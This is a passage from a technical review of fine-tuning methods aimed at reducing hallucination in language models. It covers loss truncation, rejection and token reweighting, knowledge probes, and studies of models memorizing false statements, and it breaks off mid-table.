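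Masking the loss on a token leaves the token in the text, so the model still learns to write the words that lead up to it and then has to produce something in its place. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an article about a cancer research centre in Manchester that doesn't say how much funding the centre received. The training summary gives the amount as £12.8 million. An ordinary BART model's six highest-ranked summaries all said that the university "has been awarded" money, but each gave a different amount, from £1.2 million to £5 million.

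Cao and colleagues instead let the model reject a token. Let $r_t$ be the probability of rejection at position $t$, and let $\ell_t$ be the loss on the demonstrated token when only real tokens count. The loss at that position is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = (1-r_t)\,\ell_t - \alpha \log(1-r_t)$$

Rejection reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $r_t$ to zero gives $r_t = 1 - \alpha/\ell_t$ when $\ell_t$ is greater than $\alpha$, and otherwise the best $r_t$ is 0, so $\alpha$ acts as a loss threshold. With the default of $\alpha = 1$, a birth year with a loss of 4.6 would have a rejection probability of 0.78, and its effect on the weights would drop to 22% of normal. A token with a probability above 0.37 would not be rejected.

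Unlike masking, this teaches the model to recognize contexts in which it lacks the information. A decoding penalty can then steer its summaries away from wording with a high rejection probability. For the Manchester article, the model wrote only that details of the new centre had been revealed.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on XSum. In the table below, DAE is a classifier that judges whether a summary is faithful to its article. False entities are names, numbers and similar items that another classifier judged to be both unsupported and untrue. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the human summary:

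| Training method | Faithful summaries (DAE) | False entities | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6% | 17.2% | 45.1 |
| Truncation of whole summaries, 50% | 37.5% | 16.4% | 43.7 |
| Truncation of whole summaries, 70% | 38.8% | 15.9% | 42.7 |
| Truncation of tokens, 50% | 36.6% | 17.8% | 42.2 |
| Truncation of tokens, 70% | 41.7% | 19.9% | 35.5 |
| Rejection | 39.1% | 13.5% | 45.1 |
| Rejection with a strong decoding penalty | 43.4% | 10.8% | 41.4 |

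Truncating the loss on whole summaries helped a little here, contrary to what Goyal and colleagues found. Truncating it on individual tokens produced more faithful summaries but also more false entities, so whether it did better depends on the measure. Rejection improved both measures without reducing word overlap, which may be partly because the experiments applied rejection only to names, numbers and similar items.

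Another test by Cao and colleagues comes closer to separating unknown facts from unsupported ones. Human annotators labeled 835 entities in summaries written by BART, and the rejection model processed the same text up to each entity. It rejected 77.6% of the false entities, 13.0% of those the article supported, and 25.4% of those that were true but missing from the article. The article supports neither the false entities nor this last group, so the difference in their rejection rates suggests that rejection also reflects what the model learned in pre-training.

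There were 701 true entities and 134 false ones, so at these rates the model rejected about 104 false entities and 106 true ones. Doubling $\alpha$ reduced rejections of true entities from 15% to 6.8%, while the model still rejected 68.7% of the false ones. At those rates, about a third of its rejections would be wrong.

### Whole responses and entity tokens

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, measured the dilution directly on two summarization datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and three datasets for rewriting text in simpler language. Of those three, Cochrane contains medical reviews, MedEasi sentences from medical and encyclopedia articles, and ASSET general sentences. They called a training target non-factual if it contained a name, date, number or medical condition missing from the source.

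They compared losses before fine-tuning and after one epoch. The table below gives the average loss on non-factual content minus the average loss on factual content, first for whole targets and then for entity tokens alone. A positive number means the average loss is higher on non-factual content, as expected.

| Dataset | Whole targets, before | Whole targets, after | Entities, before | Entities, after |
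|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | −0.64 | 0.21 | 1.84 | 1.26 |
| MedEasi | −0.06 | 0.05 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| ASSET | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.89 | 3.09 |
| CNN/DailyMail | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| XSum | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.41 |

Before fine-tuning, the loss on whole targets was no higher for non-factual examples than for factual ones. After one epoch it was slightly higher, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them cleanly. The average loss on whole targets closely followed the average on tokens outside entities, as expected if those tokens dilute the signal from entity tokens. The gap between non-factual and factual examples was much larger on entity tokens in every dataset except XSum.

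The loss averages look odd, possibly because they include padding, the filler tokens that bring all targets to the same length. Before fine-tuning, the average for XSum was about 19 per token, while guessing blindly among BART's roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 10.8. After one epoch, the XSum average was about 0.05. If padding is included, the table understates the gaps for whole targets, but not the gaps on entity tokens.

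The gap on entities existed before fine-tuning in every dataset except XSum, so in the other four the starting model could have scored the entities in a single pass, without any record of training. Fine-tuning widened the gap on MedEasi and ASSET and narrowed it on Cochrane and CNN/DailyMail.

XSum may be an exception because the starting model was a version of BART already fine-tuned on XSum. This model had probably memorized many of the unsupported names, as in the late epochs of the earlier four-epoch example. Goyal and colleagues started from a BART model without this training and found lower probabilities on XSum's unsupported words. Flores and Cohan suggest that loss truncation struggled on XSum because so much of the dataset is noisy. In a sample of 100 XSum summaries, 83 contained unsupported entities.

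They then modified loss truncation to rank examples by the total loss on their entity tokens and to ignore the whole example if that total was too high. On Cochrane, the results were:

| Training method | Outputs with an unsupported entity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3% | 44.7 |
| Truncation by loss on the whole target | 42.7% | 37.6 |
| Truncation by loss on entities | 20.6% | 21.8 |

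ROUGE-L also measures word overlap with the human text. Some decline is desirable, because many Cochrane summaries state that the evidence is current to a date the source does not give, and a model that omits the date matches them less closely. But missing dates seem unlikely to explain a loss of half the overlap. In one published example, the model with entity-based truncation left out the made-up date but also wrote garbled terms such as "amnioticinfusion".

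The hallucination rate also favors vague outputs, much as FActScore favors refusals. An output counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one unsupported entity, so a model can lower its rate by naming fewer entities. Flores and Cohan do not report how many supported entities the outputs contained, so part of the large drop they measured may come from less informative summaries.

Entity-based truncation also reduced hallucination on ASSET, from 14.2% with ordinary truncation to 6.9%. It did slightly worse than ordinary truncation on the other three datasets, even though two of them had clear gaps on entities. Each result comes from a single run.

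Averaging causes the same dilution in SFT, but the losses of known and unknown names may overlap more than they do in summarization. A summarization model can copy a supported name from the source, which gives that name a low loss, whereas a chatbot has to recall even a known name from its weights. An entity-based score would also miss unknown facts stated in ordinary words, such as how a particular type of cell moves. Claim-level knowledge probes can cover such facts, but they take more work to run.

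### Choosing tokens in current models

Recent methods for choosing tokens in SFT mostly aim to improve benchmark scores. They can treat the same birth year, one the model doesn't know, in opposite ways.

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, borrow the idea of noisy labels but apply it to tokens that contribute little to learning a task. They fine-tune a reference model on part of the data and score each remaining token by how much its loss falls from the original model to the reference model:

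$$\text{Score}_t = \ell_t^{\text{original}} - \ell_t^{\text{reference}}$$

Training then uses the 60% of tokens with the highest scores. One version updates the reference model after each batch of selected data.

This method would probably keep the tokens that teach guessing. In the Estes example, a reference model that has learned to answer birth-year questions with a year has a loss of 4.6 on "1987", compared with 6.9 for the original model, so the score is 2.3 even though the reference model has no information about Estes. A known year whose probability rises from 0.85 to 0.95 has a score of only 0.11.

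With Llama-3.1-8B, the version with an updated reference model scored 59.6 on TruthfulQA, compared with 47.5 for training on all tokens. TruthfulQA measures factuality by testing whether models repeat common misconceptions, but it doesn't test fabrication about unfamiliar people. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the score fell from 65.8 to 65.1.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the reverse. Its method, selective token masking, runs the model over the demonstrations before training and masks every token with a perplexity above 2.5. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so this masks tokens with a probability below 0.4. It would mask a birth year the model never learned, but also one it had learned if other plausible years left that year with a probability below 0.4.

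Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B Instruct on programming problems reduced performance on other tasks by an average of 34.7%. With masking, the reduction was only 0.2%, and the model also did better on the programming test. At a lower learning rate, ordinary training reduced performance on other tasks by only 1.6%, so much of the original damage came from large updates. The weights also changed far less with masking, so the model may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. The main tests covered programming, mathematics, database queries and science questions, and did not measure fabrication.

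One of their comparisons supports using the model being fine-tuned to find the examples that are unknown to it. When they used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to select which tokens to mask for the 2-billion-parameter version, it worked less well than using the smaller model itself, probably because more tokens are familiar to the larger one.

*Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents XTF, which masks tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 95%, on the grounds that they contain nothing new. This rule would not mask a birth year that the model doesn't know. XTF also masks tokens that receive little attention or seem unrelated to the task. Across ten training setups, it raised average accuracy from 37.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 45.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,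 and from 30.4% to 37.1% on PubMedQA, a medical question set. The main experiments don't test fabrication.

### Weighting tokens by probability

Instead of masking improbable tokens, a developer can reduce their influence gradually. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability $p$ that the model currently gives it:

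$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\text{sg}(p)\,\log p$$

The notation sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Since the gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$,

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -p\,\frac{\nabla p}{p} = -\nabla p = \nabla(-p)$$

DFT therefore has the same gradient as the loss $-p$, and this gradient is $p$ times that of the ordinary loss $-\log p$. Without the stop-gradient, the derivative of $-p\log p$ with respect to $p$ would be $-(\log p + 1)$, which is positive when $p$ is below about 0.37. Training would then make improbable demonstrated tokens even less probable.

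The push on the demonstrated token's score, which is $1-p$ under the ordinary loss, becomes $p(1-p)$ under DFT:

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push, ordinary loss | Push, DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under the ordinary loss, an unknown year with a probability of 0.001 produces a logit gradient almost seven times as large as that of a known year with a probability of 0.85. Under DFT, the unknown year's gradient is less than a hundredth the size of the known year's.

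DFT also works from the first step, when a model may start to learn the habit of guessing. In the earlier example, 100 birth-year demonstrations lowered the score of "I don't know" by a total of 90. With DFT, they lower it by only 0.09. This protection weakens if other demonstrations teach the model to answer with a year, because that raises the probability of "1987" and therefore its weight. DFT would also slow the learning of "I don't know" if the model seldom gave that answer to begin with.

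On five mathematics benchmarks, DFT raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary SFT raised it to 18.0%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues also report gains in programming and in reasoning about images, but they did not measure factuality.

The closest factuality result may be in the XSum comparison by Cao and colleagues. Their reinforcement-learning baseline without factuality rewards appears to be GOLD, an older method that also gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It produced 33.3% faithful summaries and 17.8% false entities, slightly worse than ordinary training on both measures. GOLD differs from DFT in other ways, but this result is a reason not to assume that probability weighting reduces fabrication.

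Several later methods change the weights. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called TALR, which gives each token a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch. Since $e^{-\ell} = p$, this equals $p^{1/\tau}$, so a lower median reduces the relative weight of improbable tokens. The survey also warns that hard reasoning steps are difficult to tell from noise by loss or probability alone.

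Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning instead weights tokens by how widely the model spreads its probability. *PriFT* (2026) describes the method as suppressing tokens where the model is confident and keeping those where it is uncertain. It would suppress "Sydney" as the capital of Australia if the model is confident of Canberra. But if the model spreads its probability over 100 possible birth years, "1987" would keep a high weight. The method seems better suited to false demonstrations than to unknown ones.

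*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that all of these weights can shrink the push toward a demonstrated token but cannot reverse it, because they are never negative. Reweighting can therefore make a model slower to learn "1987", but it cannot make that demonstration teach the model to answer "I don't know".

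## Useful examples flagged and harmful examples missed

A filter that discards late-learned demonstrations can remove some that would have made the model more accurate and keep some that teach it to fabricate.

### Late learning without missing knowledge

Xue and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models failed to learn about 15% of their own training examples, also estimated how often each of their five causes was responsible. They took the 1,000 most consistent failures and looked for signs of each cause:

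| Cause | Sign | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge missing before fine-tuning | The original model answers correctly at most 80% of the time | 18.7% |
| A firm belief that contradicts the demonstration | The original model is confident of another answer, or its predictions change sharply during fine-tuning | 13.2% |
| Contradictions within the training data | Similar prompts have incompatible answers | 14.1% |
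| Later examples overwriting earlier ones | Accuracy on the early data falls as training goes on | 17.4% |
| Too little training | Accuracy still rises with more epochs | 14.6% |

Missing knowledge was the most common cause but explained less than a fifth of the failures. A developer who deleted all of these examples as "unknown" would have been wrong about at least 59% of them, and probably more, because the shares add up to only 78%. The 80% threshold is also generous, because it counts a fact as missing even if the model recalls it in seven attempts out of ten. SliCK would probably class such a fact as MaybeKnown. The models never learned these examples, though, so the mix of causes may differ for examples they learn late.

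Xue and colleagues then addressed each cause to see whether failures became less common. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model learned 65.3% of the missing knowledge after 2 epochs of fine-tuning and only 66.8% after 10. When it was further pre-trained on background documents before the same fine-tuning, it learned 82.1%. This supports the view that missing knowledge caused the failures, although PaLM 2-S eventually fit every unknown answer when Gekhman and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs.

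Overwriting was addressed by shuffling the datasets together and repeating examples from any dataset on which accuracy had dropped. Word overlap with the human versions rose from 0.41 to 0.53 on summaries from the first tenth of the training data, but barely changed on those from the last tenth (0.61 to 0.60). A developer who trains on several datasets in sequence and measures the loss at the end may therefore flag whichever dataset came first.

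Demonstrations can contradict each other even when all of them are correct. Suppose half of the demonstrations about birthplaces give only a city, such as "Warsaw", and the other half add the country, as in "Warsaw, Poland". A model that can recall every birthplace still can't predict which form an answer will take. Its average loss on the token after the city can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.7, until it memorizes which questions get which form.

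Open-ended writing has the same problem on a larger scale. If 100 words could begin a poem equally well, the one in the demonstration has a loss of 4.6, the same as John Estes's birth year when the model guesses among 100 years. The model is also likely to learn rare formats late, such as an unusual style of legal citation, because few other demonstrations push its weights in the same direction.

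A hard reasoning step can have a low probability even if the model can state every fact in it correctly. Discarding a demonstration with such a step may be especially harmful, because learning the step could help the model solve other problems, whereas learning Estes's birth year helps with only one question.

### Selection methods that prefer difficult examples

Some methods for choosing instruction data deliberately keep examples that a small-loss rule would discard. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compare several of them, including one based on instruction-following difficulty (IFD). For a prompt $x$ and response $y$,

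$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

where PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The numerator measures how surprising the response is after the prompt, and the denominator how surprising it is without one. A high ratio means that the prompt did little to help the model predict the response.

Suppose a response is only a birth year, and without the question the model gives each year a probability of 0.001, so the perplexity is 1,000. If the model has learned the year and gives it a probability of 0.85 after the question, the perplexity falls to 1.2 and the IFD is about 0.001. If the model hasn't learned the year and spreads its probability evenly over 100 years, the perplexity is 100 and the IFD is 0.1. A developer who selects for high IFD would therefore prefer the year the model hasn't learned, though in a long response the other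 tokens would dilute the difference.

Han and Huang used this method to select a tenth of Alpaca-GPT4, a set of model-written demonstrations, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on that tenth. GPT-4.1-mini then compared their responses with those of models trained on the full dataset. For the models trained on the selected tenth, wins exceeded losses by 19.8% of the prompts with Llama and 24.8% with Mistral.

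This isn't good evidence that difficult examples are harmless. The judge compared overall quality, and a fluent fabrication can win such a comparison. The main tests also have no control model trained on a random tenth of the data, so some of the gain may come from training on less data. Results on other tests were mixed. Compared with training on all the data, Llama's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 53.4% on school mathematics problems but fell from 40.9% to 35.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

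Han and Huang also measured how useful each example was in a prompt by showing the model that example and recording how much the IFD of related examples fell. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top tenth by this measure shared 10.1% of its examples with the top tenth by IFD, almost exactly what two random lists would share. On WizardLM, another instruction dataset, the overlap was 14.4%. The rank correlations over the full lists are weakly positive, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract describes the relation between difficulty and usefulness as negative.

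Measuring how useful a demonstration is in a prompt is also unlikely to reveal which facts the model doesn't know. If the model sees that the answer to a question about John Estes is "1987", it may become more willing to answer the next birth-year question with a year. That would make related examples less difficult whether or not the model knows the people in them, so a demonstration that encourages guessing could get a good score.

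### The cost of keeping only the easiest examples

Gekhman and colleagues tested what happens when all the training examples come from a single SliCK category. They kept the number of examples fixed and added a run with the natural mix of categories, in which 36% of the facts are Unknown:

| Training examples | Test accuracy, best checkpoint | Test accuracy, after 50 epochs | Accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions, best checkpoint |
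|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 60.1% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 59.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 52.9% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 67.6% |

Training on the best-known facts gave 3.1 points lower accuracy than training on MaybeKnown facts (p < 0.01). About 2.5 of those points came from the MaybeKnown test questions, which make up about a quarter of the test set and had a gap of 9.8 points. Training on facts that the model recalls only sometimes seems to teach it to retrieve other such facts more reliably.

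A filter that kept only HighlyKnown facts would have done worse than no filter. Training on the natural mix beat training on HighlyKnown facts alone by 3.0 points at the best checkpoint, and was still 1.8 points ahead after 50 epochs, when the model had fitted all the unknown facts. A real filter would also shrink the dataset, which these runs do not reproduce.

Discarding WeaklyKnown examples by mistake should do much less damage. After 50 epochs on them, the model correctly answered only 73.5% of the HighlyKnown test questions, down from 95.0% at its best checkpoint, so training on them does some of the same harm as training on Unknown examples. The important boundary is therefore between MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown, and ten greedy answers per question are enough to find it. A loss cutoff is less exact, because the model in the medical-code experiment learned partly known codes at very different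 speeds, and a strict cutoff would probably discard many MaybeKnown examples.

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) suggest that some facts near the boundary become more useful later in training. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B on MaybeKnown facts, then repeated the SliCK probe. For Qwen, 10,439 of the 97,841 facts in the two lowest categories moved up, although the model had not trained on any of them. Chance accounts for part of this, since 5,285 facts moved up between two probes of the original model.

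The second round of training used all the facts that were now MaybeKnown, plus a fifth of the HighlyKnown ones to limit forgetting. Qwen's test accuracy rose from 33.0% after the first round to 33.8%, and Llama's from 39.2% to 39.6%. On Qwen, leaving out the facts that had started as WeaklyKnown or Unknown gave 33.2%, and adding back the formerly WeaklyKnown ones gave 33.6%. Further rounds added nothing. The gains are small, but they give a developer some reason to set flagged examples aside and probe them again later instead of deleting them at once.

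Training only on MaybeKnown facts may itself weaken a model's grasp of HighlyKnown facts. After the first round, 21% of Qwen's HighlyKnown facts had dropped to a lower category, compared with 9% between two probes of the original model. Gekhman and colleagues saw almost no loss on their test questions, where accuracy on HighlyKnown facts was 98.4% after training on MaybeKnown examples and 98.7% after training on HighlyKnown ones. The difference may come from the training method, because Li and colleagues used low-rank adapters and a much higher learning rate.

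### Harmful examples with a low loss

A demonstration can have a low loss because it repeats a mistake the model already makes. Suppose a model gives 1975 a 50% probability of being Estes's birth year and the true year, 1987, a 1% probability. A false demonstration with the answer "1975" has a loss of 0.7, and a true one with "1987" has a loss of 4.6. Small-loss selection would keep the false answer and discard the correction.

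Confident mistakes of this kind are fairly common. Xue and colleagues found that, before any treatment, Qwen-7B confidently disagreed with the training answer on 12.3% of ARC science questions and 14.5% of MedMCQA medical questions. Some of the training answers could be wrong, but where they are right, a small-loss rule would tend to remove the examples that correct the model's errors.

A loss cutoff can also miss unknown examples whose answers are easy to guess. Suppose a dataset gives the occupations of 100 people the model has never encountered. Fifty are politicians, and the other fifty have fifty different occupations. A model that has learned only these frequencies gives "politician" a probability of 50% (a loss of 0.7) and each other occupation 1% (a loss of 4.6). A cutoff of 2 keeps all the politicians and discards everyone else, so it misses half of the unknown examples.

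The filter could also make the model more confident in the same guess about an unfamiliar person. In the original data, the best guess is right half the time, but in the filtered data every unfamiliar person is a politician, so training pushes the probability of "politician" toward 100%.

Fabrications written by the model itself are probably the hardest to find by their loss. Sampling favors text that the model already gives a high probability, so its own demonstrations will usually have a lower loss than those written by a person. One example comes from reinforcement learning on knowledge questions.

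### Models that memorize their own hallucinations

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In the training they examined, a model makes several attempts at each question, and an attempt is rewarded if its final answer is correct. Rewarding an attempt makes all of it more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. For example, a model might suggest that the mountain in question is in Arizona and then correctly answer "Mount Everest".

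They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, each with 4 to 30 billion total parameters, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, while QuALITY covers particular stories and articles, which were first used for additional pre-training of the models. For each question, GPT-4.1-mini checked a randomly chosen attempt with a correct final answer for false statements, using the source text for QuALITY and web sources for TriviaQA. Between 25% and 55% of the models' reasoning sentences contained a false statement, depending on the model and dataset.

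Atmakuru and Goyal turned each false statement $h$ into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement and three other wrong answers as options. The memorization score is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) - a(M_p, h)$$

where $M_p$ is the last saved model before training on the statement, $M_T$ is the final model, and $a$ is 1 if a model chooses the false statement and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the average rate at which later models choose the statement, minus the rate just before training on it.

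Scores averaged 4.83 percentage points for false statements in rewarded attempts and 0.17 points for a comparison group of false statements about questions the models did not train on. Reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in general, but that would have raised both scores. The effect appeared in all six models and on both datasets.

Retracting a false statement later in the reasoning lowered TriviaQA scores by only about 0.1 points on average. This is expected when training rewards the whole attempt, because it reinforces the false sentence as much as the correction that follows.

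Memorization was stronger on harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this happens because the training compares each attempt with the others on the same question. If the method subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, a single correct attempt out of eight has a weight of 2.65, while each of seven correct attempts out of eight has a weight of 0.38. Training would then reinforce a false statement in the single correct attempt about seven times as strongly as one in any of the seven.

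In another version of the test, the correct choice was "None of the above". The models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training on the false statement. The effect also lasted through a second epoch. A penalty for moving too far from the original model reduced scores on QuALITY by only 0.52 points.

A model that picks a false statement from four options may not produce it on its own in conversation. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the probability of generating the statements rose sharply after training on them, which makes the result more convincing. But their plot shows changes in probability and not the starting levels, so we can only infer from the models having produced these statements that a loss-based filter would have missed them.

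The experiment also differs from SFT on human demonstrations because the models learned from their own attempts, and a reward determined the size of each update. Something similar could happen in SFT if a developer has a model write demonstrations and keeps those with correct final answers. Checking the final answer would not remove false statements from the reasoning, and a learning-time score might record those statements as known from the start.

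### Signals to use alongside the loss

The Estes example suggests checking how confident the model is in some other answer. *D3* (2025), a method for choosing instruction data, does this by combining the loss on each token, $\mathcal{L}_t$, with the entropy of the model's prediction, $\mathcal{H}_t$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens:

$$\text{UPD}_t = \sigma(\mathcal{L}_t)\cdot\max\left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{H}_t}{[\log V]^{\beta}},\ 0\right)$$

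Here $\sigma$ rescales the loss to between 0 and 1, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is high when the model assigns most of the probability to a different token, and lower when it spreads the probability over many tokens.

These examples use a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\beta = 1$, and $\sigma(\mathcal{L}) = 2/(1+e^{-\mathcal{L}}) - 1$. If a model gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1%, a demonstration that names Sydney as Australia's capital has a loss of 4.6 and a score of 0.98. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 birth years, a demonstration that gives the year as 1987 also has a loss of 4.6, but its score is only 0.59. The first word of a poem with 100 equally good openings has the same loss and score as the birth year. Entropy can therefore separate demonstrations that contradict the model's beliefs from those that state facts it doesn't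 know, but it can't separate unknown facts from text that could be worded in many ways.

Telling those two apart requires comparing what the alternatives mean, since a poem can have many acceptable openings but a person has only one true birth year. For short answers, a knowledge probe can make the distinction.

The table below shows what each check should find for the main types of demonstration. These are expectations from the examples above, not measurements:

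| Demonstration | Loss | Entropy | Fact-check | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact with many plausible answers | High | High | Passes | Unknown |
| Truth that contradicts a confident belief | High | Low | Passes | Usually unknown |
| Known fact in unusual wording | High | Often high | Passes | Known |
| Unknown fact with a guessable answer | Low | Low to moderate | Passes | Often known |
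| False answer the model already believes | Low | Low | Fails | Model gives the false answer |

The knowledge probe has the most direct support. Even after fine-tuning on other facts, PaLM 2-S could answer very few of the questions that SliCK had labeled Unknown. But like the loss, the probe is less reliable when answers are guessable, because it can mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. Comparing the model's answers about a real person with its answers about invented people might help. If the model calls most invented people politicians, then correctly calling a real person a politician is weak evidence that it knows who they are. Nobody appears to have tested this as a way to filter demonstrations.

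Evidence for flagging examples when the model is confident in another answer is weaker. Xue and colleagues collected documents about the questions on which models were confidently wrong, then continued pre-training the models on those documents. Qwen-7B's rate of confident disagreement on MedMCQA fell from 14.5% to 10.7%, which suggests that some of the flagged examples reflected mistaken beliefs. The *D3* experiments combine the entropy-based score with measures of diversity and reliability and test how well models follow instructions, so they do not show whether entropy helps find unknown facts.

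An independent fact-check can catch false beliefs and the model's own fabrications. *D3* has a stronger model rate the reliability of each example, and Atmakuru and Goyal's checks against sources cost about $35 for each set of false statements from TriviaQA. But a fact-check passes every true demonstration, including the one about Estes. It would also have to cover low-loss demonstrations, since a loss-based filter keeps them.

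## Which unknown examples do harm

Finding unknown examples is useful only if they cause harm, which they could do in two ways. A model might learn to fabricate answers to unfamiliar questions, such as when John Estes was born. Or it might start giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right, such as which country Milan is in, which is called factual forgetting. Users see a confident false statement in both cases, but different demonstrations may cause each problem.

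The two harms need different tests. Researchers measure forgetting by repeating questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. To measure fabrication on unfamiliar questions, they must ask about facts the model never knew and count how often it answers instead of abstaining.

### Unfamiliar questions and the blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested for the first harm by changing the responses attached to unfamiliar examples and keeping the other training details the same. They reasoned that a model struggles to learn a separate answer to each unfamiliar question. It can still lower its loss by learning the one distribution of answers that fits all of these examples best:

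$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $s_i$ is the response attached to example $i$. Kang and colleagues call this distribution a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the question. In SFT, each response's probability is its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. For the 100 unfamiliar birth years, each year has a probability of 1%.

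Two copies of Llama 2 7B were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second model's, half of the unfamiliar examples had the answer B and half had C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

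A second experiment trained three models on TriviaQA questions with different labels. The first model was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For the second, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" responses, but on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

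The random labels are the most useful control for anyone building a detector. They show that a model learns when to abstain only if the abstentions it sees are on questions whose answers it doesn't know, so the accuracy of the detector's flags matters.

Kang and colleagues found the same behavior in reinforcement learning. They gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, a guess never scored worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right had an expected reward of $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.6. Under this reward, the model abstained more as the questions became less familiar.

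The reward models that score responses during reinforcement learning also learned to guess blindly about unfamiliar claims. One was trained on biographies by GPT-3.5, which could contain true facts that Llama 2 had no way to check, and it scored unfamiliar claims far too high. Another was trained on Llama 2's own biographies, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it avoided this error. After SFT alone, 47% of the facts in the model's biographies were true. The share was 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the second.

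These results support the guessing conjecture for entirely unfamiliar questions. But none of the TriviaQA models was trained only on familiar questions, so the experiment doesn't show what deleting the unfamiliar examples would do. A model trained only on confident answers might still guess.

### Known facts lost in fine-tuning

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* measures the second harm. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. In their run with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, they also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on held-out HighlyKnown facts. The questions were about a country's capital, the country a place is in, or the language or country of origin of a creative work.

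Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and leveled off once it had learned them. A model trained only on known facts finished at 95.8%, so training length alone does not explain the drop. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B forgot somewhat less. They finished at 85% to 86%, compared with 95% to 97% when trained only on known facts.

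Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. On MaybeKnown questions outside the training data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% after training on the mixed data, but only to about 60% after training on known facts alone. The pattern reversed on WeaklyKnown questions, where accuracy started at 15% to 17% and stayed near 14% with the mixed data, but dropped to 4% or 5% when the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts. Removing every unknown example can therefore also cause some forgetting.

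The drop was smaller with ordinary instruction data. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 demonstrations from Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and responses, and tested it on 229 well-known facts. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% by the third epoch, then ended at 79.5%. The model finished with about 17 fewer correct answers than at its peak and about six fewer than before training. This test had no version without unknown facts, so it can't show how much of the loss those facts caused.

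### Guessing, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting:

| Explanation | Why the model forgets | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of guessing | SFT rewards an answer to every question, including those the model can't answer | Similar damage whatever the new facts are about |
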